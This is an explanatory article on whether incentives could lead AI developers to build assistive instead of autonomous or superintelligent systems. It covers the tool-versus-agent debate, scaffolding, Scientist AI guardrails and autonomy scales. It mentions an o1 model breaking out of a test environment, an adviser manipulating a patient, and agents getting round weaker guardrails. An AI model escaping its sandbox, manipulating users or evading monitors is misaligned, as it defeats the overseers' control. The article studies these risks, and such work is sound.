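# Can research incentives be shaped so that groups build assistive rather than superintelligent autonomous AI?

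## Assistive AI, autonomous AI and the proposal to favour one over the other

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data or experience how to perform a task, without a programmer writing out every step. Developers can design it to help a person do a piece of work or to do all of the work itself. Some researchers and campaigners think the field focuses too much on the second aim. They want developers to build systems that help people with limited tasks and, at least for now, not to build systems that pursue goals on their own and outperform people at nearly everything. Many groups do AI research, each with its own funders and rivals, so the proposal depends on whether money, law, professional custom or agreements could lead enough of them to do this.

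Assistive AI does limited tasks that a person asks for and leaves the goals and important decisions to that person. For example, a phone app translates a menu, and the traveller decides what to order. Many authors call such systems "tool AI".

Autonomous AI pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions with little human direction. Engineers usually call such a system an agent. For example, someone might tell an agent to arrange a family holiday within a budget. It would compare flights, pay for a hotel and rebook if the airline cancelled, without checking with that person.

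Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has publicly shown such a system. A chess program on a phone can beat any grandmaster but can do nothing else, whereas a superintelligence would have the same advantage in law, engineering, persuasion and scientific research at once. According to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, programs that play the board game Go went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This shows that human ability is not a natural stopping point, though Go's fixed rules and clear winner make it a poor guide to the pace of progress in messier work.

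Autonomy is separate from superintelligence. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is autonomous but not clever. The difference between assistive and autonomous AI is one of degree. A chatbot that explains a tenancy law is assisting, but the same model acts autonomously if a user gives it an email account and tells it to settle a dispute with a landlord. Some critics argue that useful assistants tend to become agents over time.

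### Machines that extend people

The preference for computers that assist people is about as old as interactive computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. To measure how much of his own work was routine, he had kept a record of his working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as looking things up, plotting graphs and converting figures. He once spent several hours putting six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. Licklider admitted that a sample of one proves little, but the record gave him a reason to think that people and computers had complementary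 strengths.

Licklider contrasted this partnership with the automation of his day. In some large computerised control systems, he observed, the remaining operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He conceded that machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, but expected people and computers to make the main intellectual advances together in the meantime. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though Licklider added that the figure might be 10 or 500.

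Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart gave the idea a research programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). He defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His example was an imaginary architect who designs a building on a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect chooses the layout, walls and fittings, while the clerk draws the excavation, looks up catalogue information and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides what to do about the window. Engelbart thought of the computer as one part of a larger system that also included a person's language, working methods and training, so better training could count as progress as much as a faster machine. ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded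 much of the interactive computing that followed.

Neither Licklider nor Engelbart asked anyone to refrain from building anything. Licklider called it worthwhile to avoid argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, and Engelbart's programme could proceed alongside their work. Supporters of the newer proposal ask for more because they believe that research on autonomous AI could end research on assistive AI.

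### Aguirre's three properties

The fullest recent case for favouring assistive AI is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Aguirre first objects that people often explain "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the stated aim of the leading AI companies, as human-level AI without specifying which humans or which skills. He instead defines it by three properties, which a system can have to different degrees: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the capacity to adapt) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people, and superintelligence goes far beyond that. Aguirre considers the combination dangerous because it is what makes humans so effective, and a machine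 that had it could replace a person entirely.

On this view, systems that lack at least one of the three properties can remain tools. Aguirre gives examples in a later chapter, *Engineering the future*. An auction-bidding bot acts on its own but can only bid. A small language model, a program that generates text, can respond on almost any subject, but not very capably and only when prompted. AlphaGo, which defeated the world's best Go players, is highly capable, but only at one game. Aguirre counts these among the least problematic systems. Systems with two of the properties, such as a highly capable "oracle" that can answer questions on any subject but does nothing else, are more useful and carry more risk, and he expects that managing them will take major effort. He would forbid only systems that have all three.

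Aguirre's tool AI is therefore a wider category than assistive AI. It includes the bidding bot, which consults nobody before it bids, because bidding is all the bot can do. A tool AI can still be unsafe. Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw, which a careful owner can manage, and compares the forbidden kind of system to a pet tiger, which is dangerous by nature.

Aguirre adds two requirements for keeping a powerful system under human control. People should be closely involved in what it does and make the key decisions themselves. Where it acts by itself, its makers should guarantee limits on what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a stated probability that something will happen, plus a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures such as the mean time between failures. He hopes that mathematical proofs could eventually give similar assurance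 for AI, for instance that a person can always switch a program off. He says researchers can now do this only for quite short programs and simple properties.

One advantage of the test is that it permits a great deal. Aguirre argues that tools of this kind could bring almost everything people want from AI, including faster medical research, since biologists and chemists would be using them. He grants that some cures would take longer to arrive and considers that a real drawback. The test is hard to apply because all three properties come in degrees, so anyone who wants to write it into a contract or a statute has to decide how much autonomy is too much. Aguirre also favours composite systems, in which people supervise many limited components that together are both general and highly capable. Such a system already has two of the three properties, so it passes the test only if its autonomy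 stays low.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in January 2026, calls for trustworthy and controllable AI tools instead of a race to replace people. The campaigning group Ekō has been collecting signatures for it through *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*. Aguirre's essay series *A Better Path for AI* followed in May. According to what appears to be its launch text, reposted by the blog Donline (2026), the series aims to put the declaration's principles into practice. It combines a scheme that rewards controllable tools in the market, oversight that grows stricter as systems become more capable, limits on computing power, and a description of tool AI that is "economically competitive". On 11 May the Future of Life Institute released a podcast episode about the series, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, in which Aguirre discusses races for attention, emotional attachment,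 automation and superintelligence.

Whether assistive AI is economically competitive matters a good deal here. If it paid as well as autonomous AI, companies would need little persuading.

### Whether anyone can choose the direction

A common reply is that whatever people can build, someone will eventually build. The philosopher Nick Bostrom states this more carefully in his technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will in time obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom also proposed the principle of differential technological development, which recommends speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The two ideas are compatible because the order in which technologies arrive matters even if they all arrive eventually. For example, if a vaccine and an engineered virus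 are both coming, people are much safer if the vaccine comes first.

Aguirre's position fits this pattern, since he allows that humanity might one day choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once it knows how to do so safely. *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenario reports from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, imagines one future built on tool AI and another built on "defensive acceleration", in which developers prioritise technologies that protect people over those that help attackers. Favouring one kind of technology over another is awkward in AI, though, because an assistant and an agent can run on the same trained model, so a grant that improves one may well improve the other.

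The stronger claim, that superintelligence is coming soon and nobody can do anything about it, has drawn much criticism. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe. Aguirre thinks this story leaves people feeling powerless and unable to see the alternatives. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) find a similar assumption in Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for automation. They call it technological determinism, the belief that AI has an inner logic that favours replacing human labour. They argue that AI can develop in several directions, and blame the present bias towards automation partly on economic incentives and partly on the intellectual culture of computer science.

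These critics show that the claim of inevitability benefits the companies that make it, but the claim could still be true. Cases in which societies held a technology back would be better evidence against it, and Aguirre offers several, including nuclear weapons, space weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. The record is mixed, since nine states now have nuclear weapons, although far more could have built them.

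How reassuring that record is depends on what a person fears. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet and rejects the idea that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. For someone who shares that view and cares mainly about jobs and productivity, moving a fifth of research from automation to assistance would be a success. For Aguirre, the same shift might achieve nothing if the remaining four-fifths still produced a superintelligence.

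### Steering, pacing and capping

People who worry about AI often treat three different aims as one. Steering means changing what kind of AI developers build. A health ministry steers when it pays for software that marks possible tumours for a radiologist but not for an agent that diagnoses and prescribes alone. Pacing means deliberately slowing improvement in the most capable models, as companies would do if they agreed to train their next models a year later than they could. A capability cap limits how capable any model may be until its makers meet set conditions, such as convincing outside inspectors that people can control it.

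Pacing, capping and steering can each happen without the others. Pacing alone would only delay the same autonomous systems. A cap alone would still let companies build agents that stay under it, and steering alone would not limit how capable assistive systems become. Aguirre wants both steering and capping, and hopes that a cap would help with steering. He expects that if companies could no longer keep making their models larger, they would spend the money on smaller, more specialised ones. That is a guess, and they could equally spend it on turning the permitted models into better agents.

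Most of the agreements under discussion in 2026 concern pacing or caps, not the kind of AI that companies build. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter, for example, reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for the option of a slowdown. A company could accept that request in full and still build what it had planned, so its willingness to slow down would be little evidence that it was willing to build something else.

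### The groups whose choices matter

A research group here means any team able to advance AI. The most visible are frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models of their time. Aguirre points out that all three began with the specific goal of developing AGI, so autonomy is one of their original aims as well as a source of revenue. Many smaller firms build products on other companies' models and decide whether a customer gets an assistant or an agent.

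University laboratories and non-profit institutes usually have far less computing power, but they invent methods and publish them for anyone to use. They depend on grants and their reputation among colleagues. Government and military laboratories answer to officials who may care more about a rival state than about a market. Some companies and volunteer projects release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The best of these models now come from China. Once a model is public, its makers cannot recall it, even if they change their minds about how people should use it.

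These groups respond to different pressures, and all of them work in a field that has already moved far toward autonomy. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties and that companies were only beginning to invest heavily in it. As of December 2026, the leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading companies. Anyone who wants to favour assistive AI now has to redirect research that is well under way and products that customers already pay for.

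## Whether a system built to assist stays assistive

Anyone who wants to reward assistive AI through a grant, a tax or a treaty has to be able to recognise it, and needs some reason to expect that it will still be assistive a year later. If a short piece of extra software can turn an assistant into an agent, money meant for assistants may end up paying for agents. Since at least 2012, before the systems in question existed, researchers have disagreed about how firm the boundary between assistants and agents is.

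### Karnofsky's tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for, among other things, planning for AI that acts in the world and hardly considering AI that only advises. A reader reposted this complaint as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). Karnofsky's example of an advisory system was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that nothing would lead the program to trick the driver, because it has no goal of getting the driver onto a particular road.

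Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by the last step in its instructions. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed body of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually write either step, so Karnofsky expected that they could run even a very capable general AI in "tool mode". He distinguished this from the older idea of an oracle, an AI that people confine and question, because an oracle has goals of its own and his tool would not.

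Critics told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that the tool could recommend what data to collect, and that its owners could let it skip particular human reviews once those steps had proved reliable. That is sensible engineering, but it is also how an assistant gradually becomes an agent. Karnofsky took seriously the worry that some teams would build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

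Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He accepted that tool AI might be the right approach, but argued mainly that an adviser good enough to matter would contain much of the same machinery as an agent and would need the same safety work. A planner cannot try every possible action, so it has to search cleverly. Even for the Rubik's cube, he noted, people took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20. A system that plans better than people would have to invent search methods of this kind, and its advice would depend on workings its users do not understand.

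Asking an assistive system to explain its advice has limited value. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers could reward the system for being understood or for leaving the user satisfied, but it would then choose its words for their effect on a person. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and close, and the patient gives up on life, which ends the disease at no cost.

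This failure can occur only if a system selects its answers based on what happens after someone reads them. Google Maps does not do that, and in principle neither would a system trained only to be accurate. Much of the later research is about whether training can prevent that kind of selection.

The two also disagreed about what software normally does. Karnofsky thought practically all of it could run as a tool. Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers build in a step for human input only where that input is worth the delay.

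### Branwen's two arguments

The writer Gwern Branwen generalized that observation about delay in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. Branwen argues that agents will be more economically valuable and more intelligent than tools. The pressure to turn tools into agents comes from the people who build and buy the systems.

The economic argument is that the better an assistant becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person it assists. It uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the limits of speeding up one part of a job. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time, even infinitely fast software cannot make the whole job more than 1/*h* times faster. In Branwen's example, a human overseer causes half of a trading program's delay, so the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now with the overseer in place.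 Similarly, suppose an insurance claim needs nine hours of drafting and one hour of checking. Software that drafts instantly makes the office ten times faster, but checking then takes all the remaining time, so the office can only speed up further by checking less.

The person's contribution may shrink as well. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the machine's suggestions. From around 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a mouse slip. Chess has clear rules and quick results, so the same decline may take much longer in medicine or law, where people disagree about what a good result is. Branwen also concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together could slow or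 stop the adoption of agents. Any incentive for assistive AI would have to rely on pressures like these.

Branwen's less familiar argument, about intelligence, is that learning involves choices. A system can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how to design its successor and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that adjusts as results arrive can often finish with a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Branwen also gives a short proof that agents can always match tools, because an agent can do as well as a tool by not acting, and better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

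This argument doesn't distinguish a system's choices about its own calculations from its choices about actions in the world. A model makes a choice, in a sense, when it gives more weight to one word in a sentence, but it is not sending emails or moving money. A system could have great freedom over its calculations without any freedom to act outside them. Choosing experiments is a harder case because somebody has to carry them out, but a laboratory can have a person approve each one.

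The history of language models partly supports each side. They acquired broad abilities mainly by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing their own data or acting in the world. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, an online discussion, one contributor judged both sides of the 2012 exchange "fairly wrong", because single systems had become far more general than the tool camp expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". The second part of that judgement is now out of date, because developers have since made their leading models into agents on purpose, as Branwen's economic argument would predict. The If Anyone Builds It page *Aren't AIs just tools?*, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, argues that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke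 out of its test environment to repair a faulty test, but one incident is weak evidence for a general law.

### How a question-answering model becomes an agent

Karnofsky's two endings, summarise or execute, make it sound as if the programmer decides once. With a language model, anyone who can send it questions can decide again. Suppose a small firm has a model that only answers questions, and a customer has not paid an invoice. An ordinary program with no intelligence of its own can do the following:

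1. It sends the model the goal, which is to get the invoice paid, along with a list of possible actions such as emailing the customer or checking the bank account. It asks which step to take next.
2. It carries out the step that the model names.
3. It writes the result into a running record, for example that the customer replied and disputes the amount.
4. It sends the goal and the whole record back to the model and asks again, until the model answers that the job is done.

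The model is the same as before, but the record gives it a memory, and the outer program, which engineers call a scaffold, lets it act. Together they pursue a goal over many steps, so the firm now has an autonomous system.

The method works even if the model outputs only probabilities. The scaffold lists candidate actions and has the model estimate how likely each is to get the invoice paid. If the estimates are 40 per cent for a reminder, 60 for a phone call and 70 for a threat of legal action, a scaffold with a rule to pick the highest will send the threat. The preference for the threat comes from the rule, not the model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a user could turn the non-agentic design they propose into an agent in much this way, deliberately or by accident.

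A tool AI might recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, describes asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let it act. If an insurer asks how to settle claims more cheaply, the correct answer could be to stop reviewing the AI's decisions.

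"Assistive" therefore describes a whole arrangement of model, scaffold, permissions and people, and nobody can tell whether a system is assistive by examining the model alone. A company that hosts its own model can at least watch for repeated queries that look like a loop and refuse to answer them, but the makers of an open-weight model cannot, because users run it on their own machines.

### Drexler's alternative of many services

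The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether very capable AI needs to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, he started from how organisations develop AI. A team builds a system for a task, tests it and releases it as a product or service. As AI automates more of this work, new services arrive faster, including services that develop other services. Drexler argued that these services together could eventually do anything people might ask of a superintelligence, without any single system having its own goals about the world. Fast improvement would come from an automated research industry, rather than from a machine rewriting its own code as others expected.

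Each service has a limited task, a limited budget and an end point. A city that wanted a bridge, for example, might ask one service for competing designs, a separately developed service to look for weaknesses and another to estimate the costs. The council would then choose. Drexler thought that developers could prevent such systems from colluding by building them differently and giving them different information. To address the worry about manipulation, he suggested that designers can score a plan on how well it would work and not on whether the client accepts it, so nothing pushes the system towards persuasion.

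Drexler's model shows that an AI system can be highly capable without being a single all-purpose agent. It does not show that nobody will build such an agent, and Drexler never claimed that. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he wrote of concerns about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated". It adds that anyone who can build trustworthy general AI from tool components can probably build a dangerous agent with the same methods.

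Amdahl's law is also a problem for the services model, since each point where a person chooses between proposals adds delay, and a customer can save time by letting a scaffold choose. Developments since 2019 have been mixed for the model. Companies do sell AI as a service and divide large jobs among several systems, but the same general model often fills all the roles, which weakens the hope that separately built systems will catch one another's errors.

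### The design of Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has proposed the most detailed design for a capable system without goals. He calls it Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who wants to understand the world and has no stake in how it turns out. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, with philanthropic money in June 2025 to develop the design.

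Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars" of agency, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system, goal-directedness is its tendency to prefer some outcomes over others, and intelligence is its ability to gain and use knowledge. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear. Scientist AI is designed to be intelligent but have no goals, and it can only report probabilities. Aguirre's three properties look similar, but his "autonomy" roughly combines affordances and goal-directedness.

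The system has two main components. A world model proposes theories that could explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Given a question *X*, the probability of an answer *Y* is an average over the theories *T*, weighted by how credible each one is in light of the data *D*:

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

A theory gains weight by fitting the data and loses weight for being long. Every extra bit needed to write it down halves its starting probability, so a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. The system averages the theories' predictions by weight, which makes it cautious. Suppose two equally long theories fit the data equally well, but one predicts that an action is harmless and the other that it is certainly deadly. The system reports a 50 per cent chance of death, whereas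 an ordinary neural network might settle on the harmless theory and report almost no risk.

Most training text records what people say, and people lie, boast and argue for their own interests. A model that learns to continue such text may learn to imitate the motives behind it. Scientist AI's training data would instead present most text as a report that somebody said something. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Flat Earth Society page which states that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The data would record as fact only that the society wrote this. The truth of the claim would be left unobserved, and the system would have to estimate it from everything else it knows.

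The training process must also never reward the system for the effects of its answers, a requirement the 2026 paper calls consequence-invariance. Today's chatbots don't meet it, because developers train them partly on whether people like their replies, which teaches them to influence people. A Scientist AI may predict the effects of an answer, but no training signal may favour a version of it because its answers had desirable effects. The requirement is meant to prevent the failure in Yudkowsky's example of the patient.

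Other precautions deal with subtler ways the system could influence events. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next. A forecast can help cause the outcome it predicts, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote. In such cases, users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer.

### Three proposed uses

Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI to help with research, to check the actions of other AI systems and to help build more powerful AI safely. In research, the system would consider several theories and suggest the experiment most likely to distinguish between them. People would perform or simulate the experiment and add the result to the data. This partly answers Branwen by showing how a system could choose informative experiments without carrying them out.

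As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm and block any action above a set threshold. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic scaffold proposes installing a software patch and Scientist AI forecasts the consequences. If an instruction such as "do no harm" has several plausible meanings, the guardrail could block an action that is dangerous under any one of them. Bengio and colleagues expect to build an early version by adapting existing language models. They say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, or the agent may get round it. A guardrail for the best agents would therefore have to keep pace with the frontier companies' models.

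Using Scientist AI as a guardrail or to help build more powerful AI is partly at odds with the aim of favouring assistive AI. A good guardrail makes agents safer to sell, so it could increase demand for them. Helping to build more powerful AI explicitly includes designing superintelligent systems, which many supporters of assistive AI want nobody to build for now. Bengio and colleagues present Scientist AI as a safer way to make progress, and their paper also says that technical measures are not enough without laws, legal incentives and treaties.

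### What the 2026 results cover

The main result so far is a mathematical argument. On 2 July 2026 LawZero announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* as a formal safety case. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a chosen harm above an acceptable level even behind its own guardrail. Their theorem says that

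probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, they group possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The theorem follows in a few lines once *C* and *R* are defined, so its usefulness depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users for such a harm to occur. If one predictor in 100 made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000,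 or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. The caveat matters because errors in AI systems often have a common cause. A predictor with one blind spot, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, might make most of the 10,000 errors, and *R* would then be far larger.

They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful effects. They admit that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. Researchers could disprove the claim about *R* by finding many dangerous predictors with similar accuracy, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

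A further objection is that a network might develop goals it was not trained to have. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor would have to either reveal its plans in its explanations or keep up a pattern of coordinated errors, which would usually be rare and make its predictions less accurate. A related problem is "eliciting latent knowledge", getting a model to report what it has learned instead of what a person would say. Scientist AI helps by letting users ask directly whether a claim is true. But the 2026 paper concedes that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, so the problem is only partly solved.

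The argument is also some way from a working system. The paper sets out requirements for converting raw text into reports of who said what, but gives no finished procedure and leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the proposed methods for inferring theories only in narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than the frontier companies' models. In experiments by LawZero, existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. These experiments bear on whether a model could detect that it is being trained, but they did not test Scientist AI.

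The guarantee's most important limit here is that it covers only the predictor, not people who misuse an honest predictor or agents that developers build on top of one. Bengio now intends to build such agents himself. He told Robert Wiblin in an April 2026 interview that the next step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI with the same kind of safety guarantees. It would work much like the invoice example, by using the predictor to find actions that would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A year earlier, in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he had described his work as a possible path to safe agents.

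His reason was that the world is demanding agents. So the best-known design for AI without agency is becoming a component of agents, partly because of the pressure that Branwen described. It could still be an improvement. Some of the goals of today's agents may be in the model's parameters, where nobody can read them, but in Bengio's version all the goals should be in the scaffold, which is ordinary code that an inspector can examine.

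### Defining a tool by whether people can control it

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, bases the distinction on control instead. *The Hopium Wars*, his 2024 essay against a race to AGI, describes tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. By this definition, the number of steps a system takes by itself doesn't matter. A program that works all night on a company's accounts is a tool if its owner can reliably direct and stop it, while even a chatbot that only answers questions fails the definition if it steers users in ways that nobody can detect or correct.

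This definition addresses what people actually fear, and nobody can evade it by adding a loop to a permitted model, because the resulting system would have to be controllable too. It also allows useful products that a ban on autonomy would exclude.

Tegmark's definition is a good statement of what society should want, but a funder who adopted it would need a separate test of control, and would no longer be favouring assistive AI over autonomous AI as such. Whether a very capable system is controllable is the central unsolved question of AI safety, and a company that is confident in its agents can call all of them tools. A buyer can check in an afternoon whether a product makes payments without asking, but checking that it will remain under control in untried situations is far harder, as the limits of the 2026 theorem show. Aguirre's demand for a stated probability, with a reason to believe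 it, is one attempt at a test of control.

### Scales of autonomy

Autonomy is easier to observe than control, and several groups have published scales for it. The scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. The levels describe who leads the work, and the same model can be at different levels depending on how people use it.

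*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the AI when needed. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences and expertise. At level 4 the user is an approver whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user only observes. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. An incentive to build assistive AI would depend on that separation being possible.

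*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, rates software by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, then which functions to run, then whether to continue for another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Peter Cihon and colleagues (2025), scores an agent's scaffold code on the impact the agent can have and the human oversight it receives. Inspectors can do this without running the agent, which avoids some of the cost and risk of a live test.

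These scales can give the same product very different ratings. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an assistant that writes a program, runs it and corrects the errors is at level 2 of 5 if a programmer plans the work with it and steps in whenever they like. It is at level 4 if the programmer leaves it running overnight and it asks only before deleting files. Mitchell and colleagues would put it at the top level in both cases, because it writes and runs new code. They would give the same rating to a chatbot that writes ten lines of code to draw a chart from a spreadsheet.

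A grant that required level 2 or below on Feng and colleagues' scale would therefore depend on a setting that customers can change after the grant is paid, so the funder would have to check how people use the product. A grant that excluded systems at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale would be easier to enforce by checking the code, but it would rule out the chatbot that draws charts.

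## Why companies and research teams are drawn to autonomy

Branwen's economic argument explains why customers might prefer agents to assistants. Companies and laboratories also have their own reasons to build agents, and anyone who hopes to change their minds needs some idea of how strong those reasons are. One measure of their strength is the payoff gap, which is how much more a group expects to gain from building autonomous AI than from building assistive AI. The gain can include money, scientific fame, and the satisfaction of building something that nobody has built before.

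As a simplification, suppose that a group turns to assistive work when

subsidy + tax + expected liability + lost reputation > payoff gap

The subsidy is the extra money the group gets for choosing assistive work, and the tax is the extra money it pays for choosing autonomous work. Expected liability is the extra compensation the group might owe for harm if it builds an autonomous system, multiplied by the chance of owing it. Lost reputation is the cost of the employees, customers and goodwill the group would lose by building autonomous AI.

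For example, a company might expect to earn $50 million from an agent that settles insurance claims, or $30 million from an assistant for the staff who settle them, a payoff gap of $20 million. A grant for the assistant is worth $5 million, a tax on the agent would cost $4 million, and the agent would do $6 million of damage to the company's reputation. There is also a 1 per cent chance that a court will order the company to pay $300 million for the agent's mistakes, which adds $3 million. The total is $18 million, which is less than the gap, so the company builds the agent. If the chance of losing in court were 2 per cent, the total would be $21 million and the company would do better to build the assistant.

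Real groups rarely know these numbers, and people in the same company may disagree about them. Fear that a rival will build the agent anyway can also widen the gap. The inequality is still useful because several weak incentives can together outweigh a gap that none could outweigh alone. Research grants raise the subsidy, lawsuits raise the expected liability, and colleagues who refuse to join a project increase the harm to its reputation.

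### What a seller can charge

A company can charge more for AI that replaces a worker than for AI that assists one, because a replacement can save the employer the worker's whole wage. Suppose a bookkeeper costs an employer $60,000 a year. An assistant that lets the bookkeeper do a quarter more work is worth about $15,000 a year to the employer, but a system that does the whole job could be worth up to $60,000. The most a seller could charge is therefore four times as high for the replacement, though competition would push both prices down.

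Frontier companies seem to want the money that employers now spend on wages. In the opinion article *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) writes that Anthropic was boasting of a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A total addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer, so the figure is partly a sales pitch. But it is about a quarter of what the world economy produces in a year and far more than the world spends on software, so it probably includes a large share of the work that employers now pay people to do.

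Estimates this large make even small chances valuable. A company that saw a one in 100 chance of winning 1 per cent of that market would value the chance at $3 billion. A grant of a few million dollars would hardly affect its choice, though it might well sway a university laboratory with no such prospects.

Employers can replace wages with software without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people. *Working with AI* (2026) reports on Anthropic's interviews with people at 58 companies that use its Claude models. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Reorganising takes time and effort, so the savings come more slowly than the bookkeeper example suggests. Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, who may be more enthusiastic about AI than most companies.

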